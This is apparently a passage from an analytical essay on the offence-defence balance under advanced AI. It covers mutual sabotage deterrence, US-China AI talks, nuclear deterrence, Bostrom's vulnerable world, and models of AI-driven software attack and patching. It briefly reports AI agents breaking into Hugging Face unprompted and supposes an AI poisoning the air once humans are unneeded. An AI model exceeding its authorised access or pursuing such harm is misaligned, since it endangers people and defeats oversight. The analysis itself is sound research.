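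In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford rejects the idea that the threat of sabotage would keep states from racing. One reason to doubt it is that sabotage usually delays a project without changing who wants to win. If an attack sets a project back six months, the attacker has to succeed again six months later, against people who now know what to look for. If the leader's AI is also better at computer security, each attempt may be harder than the last. The weaker side then has the same reason to attack early as in Powell's model.

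Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to the critics that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that capable states would probably threaten a dangerous project even without a doctrine for doing so, and that the right measures could turn this impulse into stable deterrence. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post that applies Fearon's reasoning to the race, gives their first claim some support. It finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state approaches superintelligence, mostly because of the commitment problem.

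But states can be likely to try sabotage even when it is unlikely to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja have a good reason to want rules for sabotage, whatever its chances. The critics doubt that those rules would deter anyone, and a state's willingness to attack does not settle whether they would.

### Keeping sabotage from becoming a war

MAIM would do more harm than good if the first cyberattack led to a general war. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to agree on what each step of the escalation ladder means, and to build data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. They prefer cyberattacks to missiles, partly because training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, which makes sabotage hard to recognise.

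That secrecy reduces the risk of retaliation, but it also weakens deterrence. A developer that blames a failed training run on faulty software will fix the software and start again. To deter the next attempt, the saboteur has to reveal that the failure was sabotage, and then its victim may retaliate. The authors want it to be common knowledge that states are ready to sabotage each other, even if individual operations stay secret. This might work for governments that already fear each other's hackers, though they would then tend to suspect sabotage when there was none.

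Accidents could also be hard to tell apart from attacks. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese AI laboratory without being instructed to, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, Chinese officials would have to decide quickly whether the break-in was an accident or the first step in a deliberate escalation.

### Which technologies to spread

This kind of deterrence works only against someone with a large project to lose. A small group that steals or downloads a dangerous model may have no data centre worth attacking and may not care about retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and say that MAIM, like nuclear deterrence, requires rational actors. They propose keeping the most dangerous capabilities away from small groups.

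Many technologies serve both attack and defence. The authors would spread those that favour defence as widely as possible, and restrict those that favour attack only if they could also cause a catastrophe, since plenty of tools give a criminal some advantage without endangering a whole society. To enforce the restriction, they propose that governments track advanced AI chips, that developers protect model weights from thieves, and that AI systems refuse dangerous requests from unknown users.

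This rule is more careful than Yann LeCun's argument for spreading AI as widely as possible, which works only if the technology favours defence. The rule is easiest to apply to separate tools. A general AI model is harder to classify, because the same knowledge of biology may help one user design a vaccine and another design a pathogen. A company that runs the model on its own computers can give these users different access, but once people can download the weights, they can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

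Restrictions may also be short-lived. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so if developers keep releasing them, a dangerous ability in a closed model could be available to almost anyone within a year. That delay is still valuable if defenders can use it to prepare.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

The United States and China have tried several times to share information about AI. The results are partial evidence about whether rivals could support a scheme like MAIM, which requires each side to know something about the other's projects.

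Early talks between the U.S. and China about AI went badly. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes a 2024 meeting in Switzerland at which Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls, which they saw as an effort to hold China back. Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, said that the Chinese naturally see any American proposal for limits "as being a trap". This suspicion makes sense for a country that is behind, because equal limits could lock in the leader's advantage. The two governments still agreed that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

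Interest revived in 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in the United States and China. In September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI, to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and the Chinese State Council called it an AI dialogue, but their statements otherwise matched closely (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*).

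The announcement left out the most important details. InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the announcement gave no starting date for the channel and did not define which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the two countries to use the channel for fairly modest purposes. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely reason to send a warning would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gives the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Such warnings would help the governments tell accidents from sabotage, if each believed the other's explanation.

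Neither government would learn from them how close the other was to superintelligence. A state deciding whether to sabotage a project needs to know what the project is about to achieve, but an incident channel reports only what has already gone wrong. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the limit of what the relationship could support. He said China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

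US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a plan in November that is closer to what MAIM requires. He expects the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state media report *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (Sputnik, 2026). If both sides tested for the same dangerous abilities in the same way, they could at least agree on what a threshold meant. But they can exchange methods without revealing the test results that a worried rival would want to see.

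EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that the channel was still under development on 12 November. Triolo told VOA that before the channel could work, both governments would have to require their own major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones were serious enough to pass on.

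## Nuclear weapons: a balance without a defence

Hendrycks and colleagues modelled their scheme for AI sabotage on nuclear deterrence, the best-known case of rivals holding each other in check. No country can reliably defend against a large nuclear strike, yet none has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki in August 1945. So a balance of power can survive even when offence is far stronger than defence. Whether many AI agents could keep such a balance depends on what has kept the peace among nuclear states.

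### How retaliation replaced defence

In the Second World War, an air defence that shot down 10% of the bombers on every raid could wear down a bombing campaign, because only 35% of the aircraft would be left after ten raids. Against nuclear weapons, even a much better defence would fail. If an attacker fires 1,000 warheads and the defence stops 90% of them, 100 still arrive. Each can destroy much of a city, so the attacker doesn't need a second raid.

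Governments therefore came to rely on the threat of hitting back, where similar arithmetic favours the victim. An attacker that destroys 95% of a rival's 1,000 warheads on the ground still faces the other 50, and could lose dozens of cities. Strategists call the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack a second-strike capability. If both countries have one, neither can win by striking first.

This requires weapons that survive the first strike. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reports in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that many strategists think both superpowers had reasonably secure second-strike forces by the mid-1960s. Before then, American war plans leaned much more towards striking first in a crisis. Submarines helped most, because an attacker was unlikely to find them all. Other ways of protecting weapons had drawbacks. Keeping bombers in the air around the clock was expensive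 and made accidents more likely, and a country with enough missiles in hardened silos could use them to destroy the other side's. Even submarines may have been less safe than people believed. A former commander of the US Pacific Fleet said that the Americans once knew exactly where the Soviet ones were.

The victim also has to know whom to retaliate against. Identifying the attacker was fairly easy in the Cold War, because satellites and radar could detect missile launches and very few countries had the missiles. A bomb hidden in a shipping container would be harder to trace, though investigators could compare its debris with what they knew about each country's nuclear material.

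A nuclear attack would have few suspects, which helps deterrence. A bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. As far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has ever had one. Because there are so few nuclear powers, each can study the others closely and keep lines of communication open.

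Finally, the leaders of those states would risk their cities and their governments' survival by starting a nuclear war. Deterrence can therefore work even on brutal leaders, as long as they want to stay in power.

### Why a shield can be dangerous

A missile defence can make a first strike more attractive, even though it only destroys incoming weapons. A defence too weak to stop a full attack may still stop most of what a rival has left after being struck first. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads and one side builds a defence that can shoot down 90. If the rival attacks first with all its warheads, 910 get through. If the defended side attacks first and destroys 90% of the rival's warheads, the rival has 100 left and only 10 get through. The rival can foresee this, so it has a reason to build more missiles or to fire early in a crisis.

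Soviet leaders did not accept this reasoning at first. When the American defence secretary Robert McNamara put it to Premier Alexei Kosygin in 1967, Kosygin was indignant that anyone would object to a defensive weapon. Five years later, the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in effect agreeing to leave most of their people undefended. The treaty limited each country to two defended sites with 100 interceptors apiece, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site.

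President Reagan wanted a way out of this arrangement. In March 1983 he called for a defence that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", and his Strategic Defense Initiative funded research on lasers and interceptors, some of them in space. Critics replied that the Soviet Union could defeat such a system by adding warheads and decoys, which would cost less than the system itself. Paul Nitze, one of Reagan's advisers, said in 1985 that a defence had to be able to survive an attack and be cheaper to expand than the offence it faced. The programme never deployed a system that met this standard. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev nearly agreed on enormous cuts in nuclear weapons, but the talks failed because Reagan would not confine the programme to the laboratory.

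The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, and no nuclear war has followed, so deterrence can evidently work despite some missile defence. But the national system the United States then built has only a few dozen long-range interceptors, far too few to stop Russia from retaliating.

### Near-misses

Eighty years without nuclear war could mean that deterrence is dependable, or that people have been lucky. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine whose captain did not know whether war had begun. By some accounts he wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In November 1979, American warning computers showed a full-scale Soviet attack because training data had got into the live system.

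In September 1983, reflected sunlight caused a Soviet satellite system to report five American missiles in flight. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. In January 1995, Russian radar operators thought a Norwegian research rocket might be a missile, and the alert reached President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase.

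Stable governments have not always controlled the weapons either. Bostrom notes that at one point during the August 1991 coup against Gorbachev, the plotters held all three Soviet nuclear briefcases.

Experts disagree about how much luck was involved. President Kennedy thought afterwards that the Cuban missile crisis had between a one-in-three and a one-in-two chance of leading to nuclear war. Bostrom cites an estimate, based on a collection of near-misses, that the two superpowers had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war. He also cites the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, who think the danger was always very low.

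The absence of a nuclear war so far is good evidence against a very high yearly risk, but it doesn't show whether the risk is 1% or 0.1%. If the chance of nuclear war were 5% every year, the chance of getting through 80 years without one would be less than 2%. At 1% a year, it would be 45%. A yearly risk of 1% makes a nuclear war more likely than not within 69 years.

### Taking away the conditions

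Bostrom imagines a case he calls "safe first strike", in which submarines are easy to track, missile launches are hard to detect, and a nuclear explosion destroys other nuclear weapons over a much wider area than it really does. Whichever side struck first would then survive fairly well, and the other would be helpless. The same few governments would have the bombs and just as much to lose, but each would have to worry that another was about to strike. He adds that better sensors, AI and drones already threaten to undermine deterrence for states with small arsenals.

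Deterrence would also weaken if the victim could not tell who had attacked it. Suppose an attacker gains 10 from an attack and loses 100 if the victim retaliates. The attack is then worth making if the chance of retaliation is below 10%. A victim with many suspects and no good evidence may do nothing, or it may hit the wrong country and start a second war.

Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment considers what would happen if many actors could build nuclear weapons. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, which makes atomic bombs possible. Bostrom supposes that Szilard had instead discovered how to set off a nuclear explosion by sending electricity through a metal object between two sheets of glass. Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret, but he could not have persuaded other physicists to avoid the subject without telling them why. If a government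 had closed every physics department, the dismissed researchers would have tried to work out the reason, and some would have succeeded. Scientists abroad would have made the discovery anyway.

Governments could try to confiscate glass and batteries instead, but Bostrom expects them to find the political will only after several cities have been destroyed. In his optimistic scenario, people abandon the cities, live without electricity and face execution for owning banned materials. In his pessimistic scenario, society breaks up into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

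Easy nukes would also put the weapon in the hands of people who have nothing to lose, or who don't care. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual", meaning those who would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves. He lists hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity among the motives of people who might destroy a city. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would be impossible to deter, which is more than 8,000 people in a world of about eight billion. Threatening to punish them would not be enough, even if the police were certain to catch them all.

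A more destructive weapon could devastate civilisation even if it were harder to make than this. Bostrom thinks most cities might survive if five semi-skilled people could build a small nuclear bomb in a year. If the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years. He defines the devastation of civilisation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade.

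### The arithmetic of many actors

If *N* actors each have a chance *p* of using a weapon in a given year, and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one uses it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

The values in this table are invented.

| Number of actors | Yearly chance for each | Chance of at least one use in a year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 8.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 9.5% | 63% |
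| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 63% | more than 99.99% |

Each of the million actors is a thousand times less likely to use the weapon than each of the nine, but the chance that at least one of them uses it in a given year is about 70 times as high. To bring that chance back to 0.9%, each actor's yearly chance of using the weapon would have to be about one in 111 million, and no government could screen people that accurately.

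The assumption of independence is unrealistic. Nuclear states influence one another, since a crisis usually involves at least two of them and one strike is likely to provoke another. Individuals may also copy each other, and Bostrom expects a first attack to give more people the idea.

Suppose nobody uses the weapon in nine years out of ten, but in the tenth year each of the million actors has a ten-in-a-million chance of using it. Each actor's average chance is still one in a million a year. The chance of at least one attack in a randomly chosen year falls from 63% to about 10%, but a bad year brings ten attacks on average. If the weapon can destroy only a city, this clustering could be worse than one attack a year, because nobody has time to recover between attacks. If a single use can kill everyone, clustering lowers the risk in a randomly chosen year but doesn't make civilisation safe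 for long.

### What Bostrom's remedies would cost

Bostrom considers four ways to protect civilisation from such a weapon: restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing individuals and governing states. He thinks a general halt to research would be almost impossible to enforce and would itself be a catastrophe. It would still make sense to slow down particularly dangerous work, such as research into cheaper ways of enriching uranium, and to speed up work on protective technologies.

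Bostrom also doubts that changing people's motives would help much. If a single willing attacker is enough, halving the number of such people may not help at all. Suppose the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation could be anywhere from one ten-thousandth of those who exist to all of them, with each power of ten in that range equally likely. Halving the number of attackers would then prevent the disaster in only about 7.5% of cases. Bostrom's own suggestion is 5% or 10%.

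That leaves policing and government. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show how far policing might have to go. Everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones, and AI watches the recordings and alerts human officers to anything suspicious. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person each year, or less than 1% of the world's output. He thinks that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public might even accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

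A despot could use the same cameras to stop a rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use them to punish people who live differently. Policing at home also wouldn't stop governments that have their own reasons to attack, so Bostrom adds a world authority strong enough to overrule them. But if bad leaders captured that authority, nobody outside it could show that another system worked better. Bostrom doesn't say whether surveillance and world government would be worth these risks, or whether a technology that makes them necessary exists. Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and worries about relying too much on governance.

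Waiting for clear proof of the danger is risky too. Bostrom points out that such a surveillance system would take years to build, while somebody could publish a recipe for mass destruction tomorrow. He suggests that governments could build the system in advance and use little of it. But a future government could then become totalitarian without having to build anything.

These remedies would largely end the balance of power they were supposed to save. States are no longer near-equals if a world authority can overrule them all, and Bostrom accepts that one sufficiently dominant superpower would be enough to prevent devastation. Real nuclear policy has required much less, because governments could control plutonium and enriched uranium instead of watching everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues hope to control AI chips in a similar way, which can work only as long as the dangerous ability depends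 on something scarce.

### Whether the balance has ever changed

Tabarrok doubts that new technology shifts the balance much, and would ask why anyone should expect such a weapon. He points out that the rate of deaths in war was about as high in 1640, when armies had swords and horses, as in 1940, when they had tanks and aircraft. He also notes that reading a human genome has become about a million times cheaper without any noticeable rise in biological attacks. He thinks people who expect AI to break this pattern have to explain why.

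*Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, a reply to Tabarrok, objects that deaths do not measure the balance. Strong offence may lead to more wars, while strong defence may make each war longer and deadlier, as in the First World War, so the same number of deaths could come from opposite conditions. The reply suggests looking at territory instead. Russia, Canada, China and the United States together now control about 30% of the world's land, while the four strongest groups 100,000 years ago surely controlled less than 1%. But territory is also an imperfect measure, because states also grow when they become better at governing large areas.

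The history of nuclear weapons supports the reply. These weapons took away the great powers' ability to protect their cities from one another, an extreme shift towards offence. Yet war deaths as a share of population have stayed far below their level in the Second World War. Anyone judging the balance by deaths alone would conclude that nuclear weapons made little difference or helped the defence.

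The reply also argues that a temporary advantage is enough for disaster, because a conquered people gain nothing if their conquerors later have to defend themselves. It points out that an AI could make the air unbreathable without harming itself, provided it no longer needed human labour. Such an AI would not need a defence against its own weapon, though Tabarrok's explanation for stability assumes that every attacker does. The leaders of nuclear-armed governments are not immune to their own weapons in this way, because they live in cities too.

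The paper also finds that the worst wars have killed a growing share of the world's people since 1600, and less convincingly takes this as a sign that weapons have become more destructive, even after allowing for defences. A reader noted that war may instead have become less local. The English Civil War killed perhaps 4.5% of the country's people but barely affected the global rate, while the world wars involved much of the planet at once.

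### When a stronger offence makes war cheaper

*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) presents a model in which states do best when defence is very strong and worst when offence has a moderate advantage. Their position improves somewhat when offence becomes overwhelming. This partly contradicts the view of Jervis and Van Evera, shared by most scholars, that a stronger offence is bad for states.

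The model has two identical states, each with an income of 1 per period. They choose how much to spend on arms, *a*, and whether to attack. Under peace, they split the disputed issues, worth *v*, equally. If the next period counts for δ times as much as this one, peace is worth

(1 − *a* + *v*/2)/(1 − δ)

to each state. War eliminates the loser. The winner gets all of *v*, values the loser's territory at *t*, pays a cost *c* in every period, and never has to spend on arms again. With a chance *p* of winning, war is worth

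1 − *a* + *p*[*v* − *c* + δ(1 + *t*)]/(1 − δ).

Suppose *v* and *t* are both 0.5, δ is 0.9, and each side has an even chance of winning. These values are invented, as are the arms spending and war costs below.

| Situation | Arms spending | Cost of war per period | Value to each state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace, with a very strong defence | 0.05 | none | 12.0 |
| Peace, with heavy spending to deter attack | 0.40 | none | 8.5 |
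| Long war, with a moderate offensive advantage | 0.40 | 0.40 | 7.9 |
| Short war, with a very strong offence | 0.10 | 0.20 | 9.2 |

In the full model, the states choose their own arms spending. They spend the most when neither attack nor defence has an edge, because extra weapons then have the most effect on who wins. As offence becomes stronger, the outcome depends more on who attacks and less on who has the bigger army, so arms spending falls. Wars also end sooner, because fewer campaigns reach a stalemate. Bressler and colleagues give the example of China in the third century BC, where new siege technology and military organisation helped the state of Qin conquer its rivals in nine years, after more than two centuries of war.

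Bressler and colleagues warn against treating this as a case for offence. Leaders have often expected a short war and got a long one, as Iraq did when it invaded Iran in 1980. They also think states would do better to unite peacefully than by conquest.

The averages in the table don't show that one of the two states no longer exists after a war. In the short war, the loser gets 0.9 and then nothing. The arms race stops because the winner has no rival left, so even the good outcome under strong offence ends the balance of power. The model has only two states, so no third state can join the weaker side.

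The model also fits nuclear weapons badly. In it, a sufficiently strong offence always leads to war. The Cold War superpowers could destroy each other but did not fight a nuclear war, because the country that struck first would have been destroyed as well. The model does not include the possibility that a defeated state could still destroy the winner. The superpowers did get the expensive peace that the model describes. Bostrom puts the cost of the world's nuclear arsenals at well over ten trillion dollars.

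### Does a technology have a balance of its own?

According to an argument made in 2026, calling a technology offensive or defensive is questionable because the balance depends on who is fighting whom and what each side wants. On this view, a change that protects a country from one enemy may expose it to another, so the outcome depends more on strategy and politics than on the technology.

Suppose that for every unit country B spends, country A has to spend 2 to attack B successfully, but 4 to defend itself against B. A is at a disadvantage either way, but attack costs it less than defence. B also gets more from attack, because each unit it spends on attack forces A to spend 4 on defence, while each unit it spends on defence adds only 2 to the cost of A's attack. Both countries therefore have a reason to strike first.

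The ABM Treaty is good evidence for this argument. An interceptor is about as defensive as a weapon can be, but it can help its owner start a war and survive the response. Whether it does depends on how many missiles the other side has and what each government believes about the other. Opinions about conventional weapons change too. In August 2026, War Room (2026), an outlet of the US Army War College, discussed a growing belief, inspired partly by the war in Ukraine, that defence and stalemate now dominate the battlefield, and how armies could start moving again.

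But strategy and politics can only partly make up for the lack of a defence. The superpowers could limit their interceptors by treaty because there were only two of them and each could check what the other had built. If anyone with some glass, metal and a battery could destroy a city, such a treaty would be impossible, because there would be too many potential attackers to negotiate with or check.

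## Software attacks: when both sides have the same AI

Software is easier to defend than a city in one respect, because once a developer has fixed a flaw, nobody can use it against a computer that has the fix. Attackers and defenders also look for the same flaws, so Barak expected that AI would not necessarily favour either side. Whether he is right depends on how many of the flaws each side finds and how long fixes take to reach the computers that need them.

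### How more searching changes the balance

Economists sometimes describe a conflict with a contest success function, which gives the attacker's expected success for every combination of what the two sides invest. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) used such functions in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* to work out what happens when both sides invest more. They point out that the ratio of attack to defence spending an attacker needs can change as both budgets grow, although writers on the subject often treat it as fixed. If $3 million of attack just beats $1 million of defence, an attacker might need more or less than $6 million to beat $2 million.

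In their model of software, a program has *N* flaws. The attacker searches hard enough to find *A* of them and the defender hard enough to find *D*, and what one side finds has no bearing on what the other finds. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker can expect to have

*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

flaws that still work. Suppose the program has 100 flaws and each side finds each flaw independently with probability *p*. The attacker then has, on average, 100*p*(1 − *p*) flaws that the defender has missed.

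| Chance that a side finds a given flaw | Flaws the attacker finds | Flaws only the attacker knows | Chance that it has at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 9 | more than 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 | more than 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 90 | 9 | more than 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.999 | 99.9 | 0.1 | about 10% |

When each side finds only a tenth of the flaws, they rarely find the same ones. If both search more, the attacker has more usable flaws, until each side finds half. Beyond that point, more searching by both leaves the attacker with fewer, because the defender has found so many. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that growing investment first favours attack and later favours defence.

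The falling average helps the defender little if a single flaw is enough to break in. At *p* = 0.9 the attacker is still almost certain to have one that works, and the defender has to find 99.9% of the flaws to bring that chance down to about 10%. The attacker also needs less effort than the defender until the defender finds about 99 of 100 flaws. If the defender finds 90, the attacker can expect one that works after finding only 10, a ninth of the effort.

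Real targets usually have more than one layer of protection, though. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, including both that attackers need only one success and that they must get through every defence. Extra layers help most when the defender has already found nearly all the flaws. Suppose an attacker has to get through three separate programs with 100 flaws each, instead of one. At *p* = 0.9 the extra layers hardly matter, because the attacker almost certainly has a working flaw in all three programs. At *p* = 0.99 they reduce the attacker's chance of getting through from 63% to 25%, and at *p* = 0.999 from about 10% to less than 0.1%.

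Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same rise and fall in a model of ground invasion. A small defending army can't cover its whole border, so an attacker can concentrate on a gap, but a large enough army leaves no gaps. Garfinkel and Dafoe do not expect missile defence to follow this pattern. Some interceptors always miss, so the more missiles both sides fire, the more get through. Unlike an interceptor, which stops one missile, a patch stops every later attack that uses the same flaw.

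Two copies of the same AI would probably not search independently. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that the flaws found by highly optimised tools may overlap more than those found by people, which would help the defender. Suppose that, for each flaw, the attacker's search has an 80% chance of repeating the defender's result. At *p* = 0.9, the attacker would then find 1.8 working flaws on average instead of 9, but would still have an 84% chance of finding at least one.

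Developers also keep adding flaws. If they add 10 a month and the defender finds 90% of existing flaws each month, about one remains after each search. If AI lets developers write five times as much code with the same number of flaws per line, five or six remain. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defence to gain a decisive advantage only if defenders can find a large majority of flaws faster than new ones appear.

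### Sharing what defenders find

The model treats everyone who wants a program fixed as one defender. If they did act as one, having many near-equal agents would help the defence a great deal. Suppose ten agents use the same program, and each independently finds half of its 100 flaws. If one agent attacks and only one other looks for flaws to fix, the attacker is left with an average of 25 flaws it can still use. If the other nine all share what they find, they miss one flaw in 512. The attacker then has an average of 0.1 usable flaws, and a 9% chance of having any.

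But an agent that reports a flaw gives up a possible weapon. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that governments and criminal groups probably stockpile flaws, and that Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on an Iranian nuclear facility, used four flaws unknown to the developer. If each of the ten agents fixed only its own copy and kept its discoveries secret, each copy would still have 50 flaws, almost all of them known to at least one rival.

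An agent that keeps software flaws secret in case it needs them leaves all the others less safe, which creates a security dilemma. AI agents would have a strong interest in escaping this dilemma because they run on software, so software attacks threaten them directly in a way that pathogens don't.

### How long a fix takes

Finding a flaw protects no one until the fix is installed. Suppose an exploit, a program that uses the flaw, takes 10 days to write, and a patch takes 10 days to write and another 20 to test and install. If AI makes writing both ten times faster but doesn't speed up testing and installation, the time needed for the exploit falls from 10 days to 1, while the time needed for the patch falls only from 30 days to 21.

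If both sides start on the same day, users are exposed for 20 days both before the speedup (day 10 to day 30) and after it (day 1 to day 21). The faster attacker can still do more harm because it can write ten times as many exploits in the same period.

AI also lengthens the exposure if the attacker learns of the flaw only from the published patch. Suppose testing takes 5 of the 20 days and installation takes the other 15. If AI cuts the time needed to write an exploit from 10 days to one, the attacker has 14 days to use it against the slowest users instead of 5.

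Researchers who find a software flaw usually tell the developer privately and wait, commonly for 90 days, before publishing it. Developers have relied on this head start for years, but it helps less if attackers with AI find the same flaw on their own in the meantime. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) argues that releasing the same AI to both sides tends to favour attackers, because defenders have more steps to complete. It also asks whether an AI company could restore the head start by giving a new model to defenders first.

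The model's three players are the company, a defender and an attacker. The company decides when each side gets the new AI, and the other two then compete for up to 48 weeks. The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and release a patch. Users then install the patch over nine weeks, a period chosen to match industry data that software companies take an average of 63 days to fix a flaw. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work one out from the released patch. Once it has an exploit, it can do damage each week in proportion to the share of computers that still lack the patch.

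Each attempt at a step succeeds with a probability that depends on the AI. Nobody has measured these probabilities, so Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 estimate them from published test results and developers' documentation, playing five security experts in turn. The table gives the average estimates for three models, with the average waiting times they imply for a single flaw.

| | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
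|---|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw (chance per week) | 7% | 22% | 31% |
| Write an exploit | 4% | 14% | 26% |
| Write a patch | 9% | 24% | 31% |
| Test a patch | 12% | 29% | 37% |
| **Average time to a working exploit** | 39 weeks | 12 weeks | 7 weeks |
| **Average time to a released patch** | 35 weeks | 13 weeks | 10 weeks |

When both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks in the model rises from 0.27 to 0.34. The defender's total loss, which includes a small penalty for every step it takes, only falls from 13.8 units to 13.2, so much better AI on both sides leaves defenders about as well off as before.

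Much of this result comes from the estimates. According to GPT-5.1's experts, the chance of writing an exploit rose 6.5-fold between the two models, while the chances of writing and testing a patch rose only about threefold. If all the probabilities for GPT-4o had quadrupled, the patch would still come out slightly before the exploit on average. The attacker's lead therefore depends on AI having improved more at attack than at defence, as well as on the defender's extra steps. The delay in installing patches is a firmer part of the argument, because it is based on industry data and better AI does not automatically shorten it.

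### What tests and real software show

Landolt and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found Mythos Preview to be the first model to complete a simulated multi-step network intrusion from start to finish. AISI's results from July 2026 suggest that attempts are also becoming cheap. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports AISI's estimates that a long run on a simulated network costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and that with two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, it costs about $46 and $1.19 respectively.

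These prices cover only the use of the model. A cheaper attempt may be more likely to fail, but an attacker could make 71 attempts at $1.19 each for the price of one at $85. If each of the 71 had an independent 5% chance of success, there would be a 97% chance that at least one succeeded.

Defenders have benefited too. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used Mythos Preview before its public release to find and fix 271 flaws, about ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6. If those flaws were already there when Opus 4.6 searched, it found at most about a tenth of the flaws in the browser. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, when so few flaws have been found, further searching by both sides helps attackers. Nobody knows how many flaws remain, so it is unclear whether Mythos Preview has found enough that further searching would now help defenders.

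The most direct comparison of attack and defence used an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. For *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) held 23 matches between teams of AI agents that all ran on this model. Each team had 15 minutes to defend one computer and attack the other team's identical one. The defenders fixed at least one flaw in 54.3% of the 46 attempts, while the attackers broke in 28.3% of the time, a statistically significant difference.

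The defenders' advantage disappeared under stricter measures. They fixed a flaw while keeping every service running in 23.9% of attempts, and did both while also keeping the attackers out in 15.2%. Neither figure differs significantly from the attackers' 28.3%. But there were so few matches that, on the strictest measure, the results are compatible with anything from a 4-percentage-point advantage for defence to a 30-point advantage for attack.

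Attackers failed to get into 33 of the 46 computers, but only 7 of those count as complete defences under the strictest measure. On the other 26, the defenders had either fixed nothing or failed to keep every service running.

Balassone and colleagues present the study as evidence against the claim that AI favours attackers. The evidence is fairly weak, and two of the authors work for the company that makes the tool they tested. People also sometimes had to redirect the agents. Each defending team had full control of one computer and could install its fix at once, which is a bigger limitation for the argument about delay.

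### Organisations that patch slowly

Installing a fix immediately can be dangerous outside a competition. Of the 25 teams in the study that fixed a flaw, 14 failed to keep every service running. Companies and hospitals test patches first, because installing them as carelessly as those teams did could do as much harm as an attacker. According to Balassone and colleagues, people who think AI favours attackers cite hospitals as an example of slow patching.

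If users install a patch at a steady rate over nine weeks, an attacker who has an exploit ready on the day of release can do about as much damage as in five weeks against computers with no patch. If installation takes 27 weeks, the attacker can do about as much as in 14. AI that writes patches faster does not change these figures, because they depend on how long users take to install a patch after its release.

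The delay is probably longest where defenders have the least money. Lohn notes that smaller organisations cannot afford large security teams or the most talented people, and that infrastructure such as water and transport is hard to protect because its systems are numerous and varied. Even if defences are good on average, there could still be many easy targets for attackers to choose from.

AI could help these organisations by making patches more reliable. In Landolt and colleagues' model, the speed of testing and writing patches affects the defender's losses more than any of the attacker's abilities does. If a hospital could trust an AI to test a patch overnight on a copy of its own systems, it would have less reason to delay installing it. The agents that interrupted services in 2025 were not reliable enough for this, though newer ones may be better.

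### Early access for defenders

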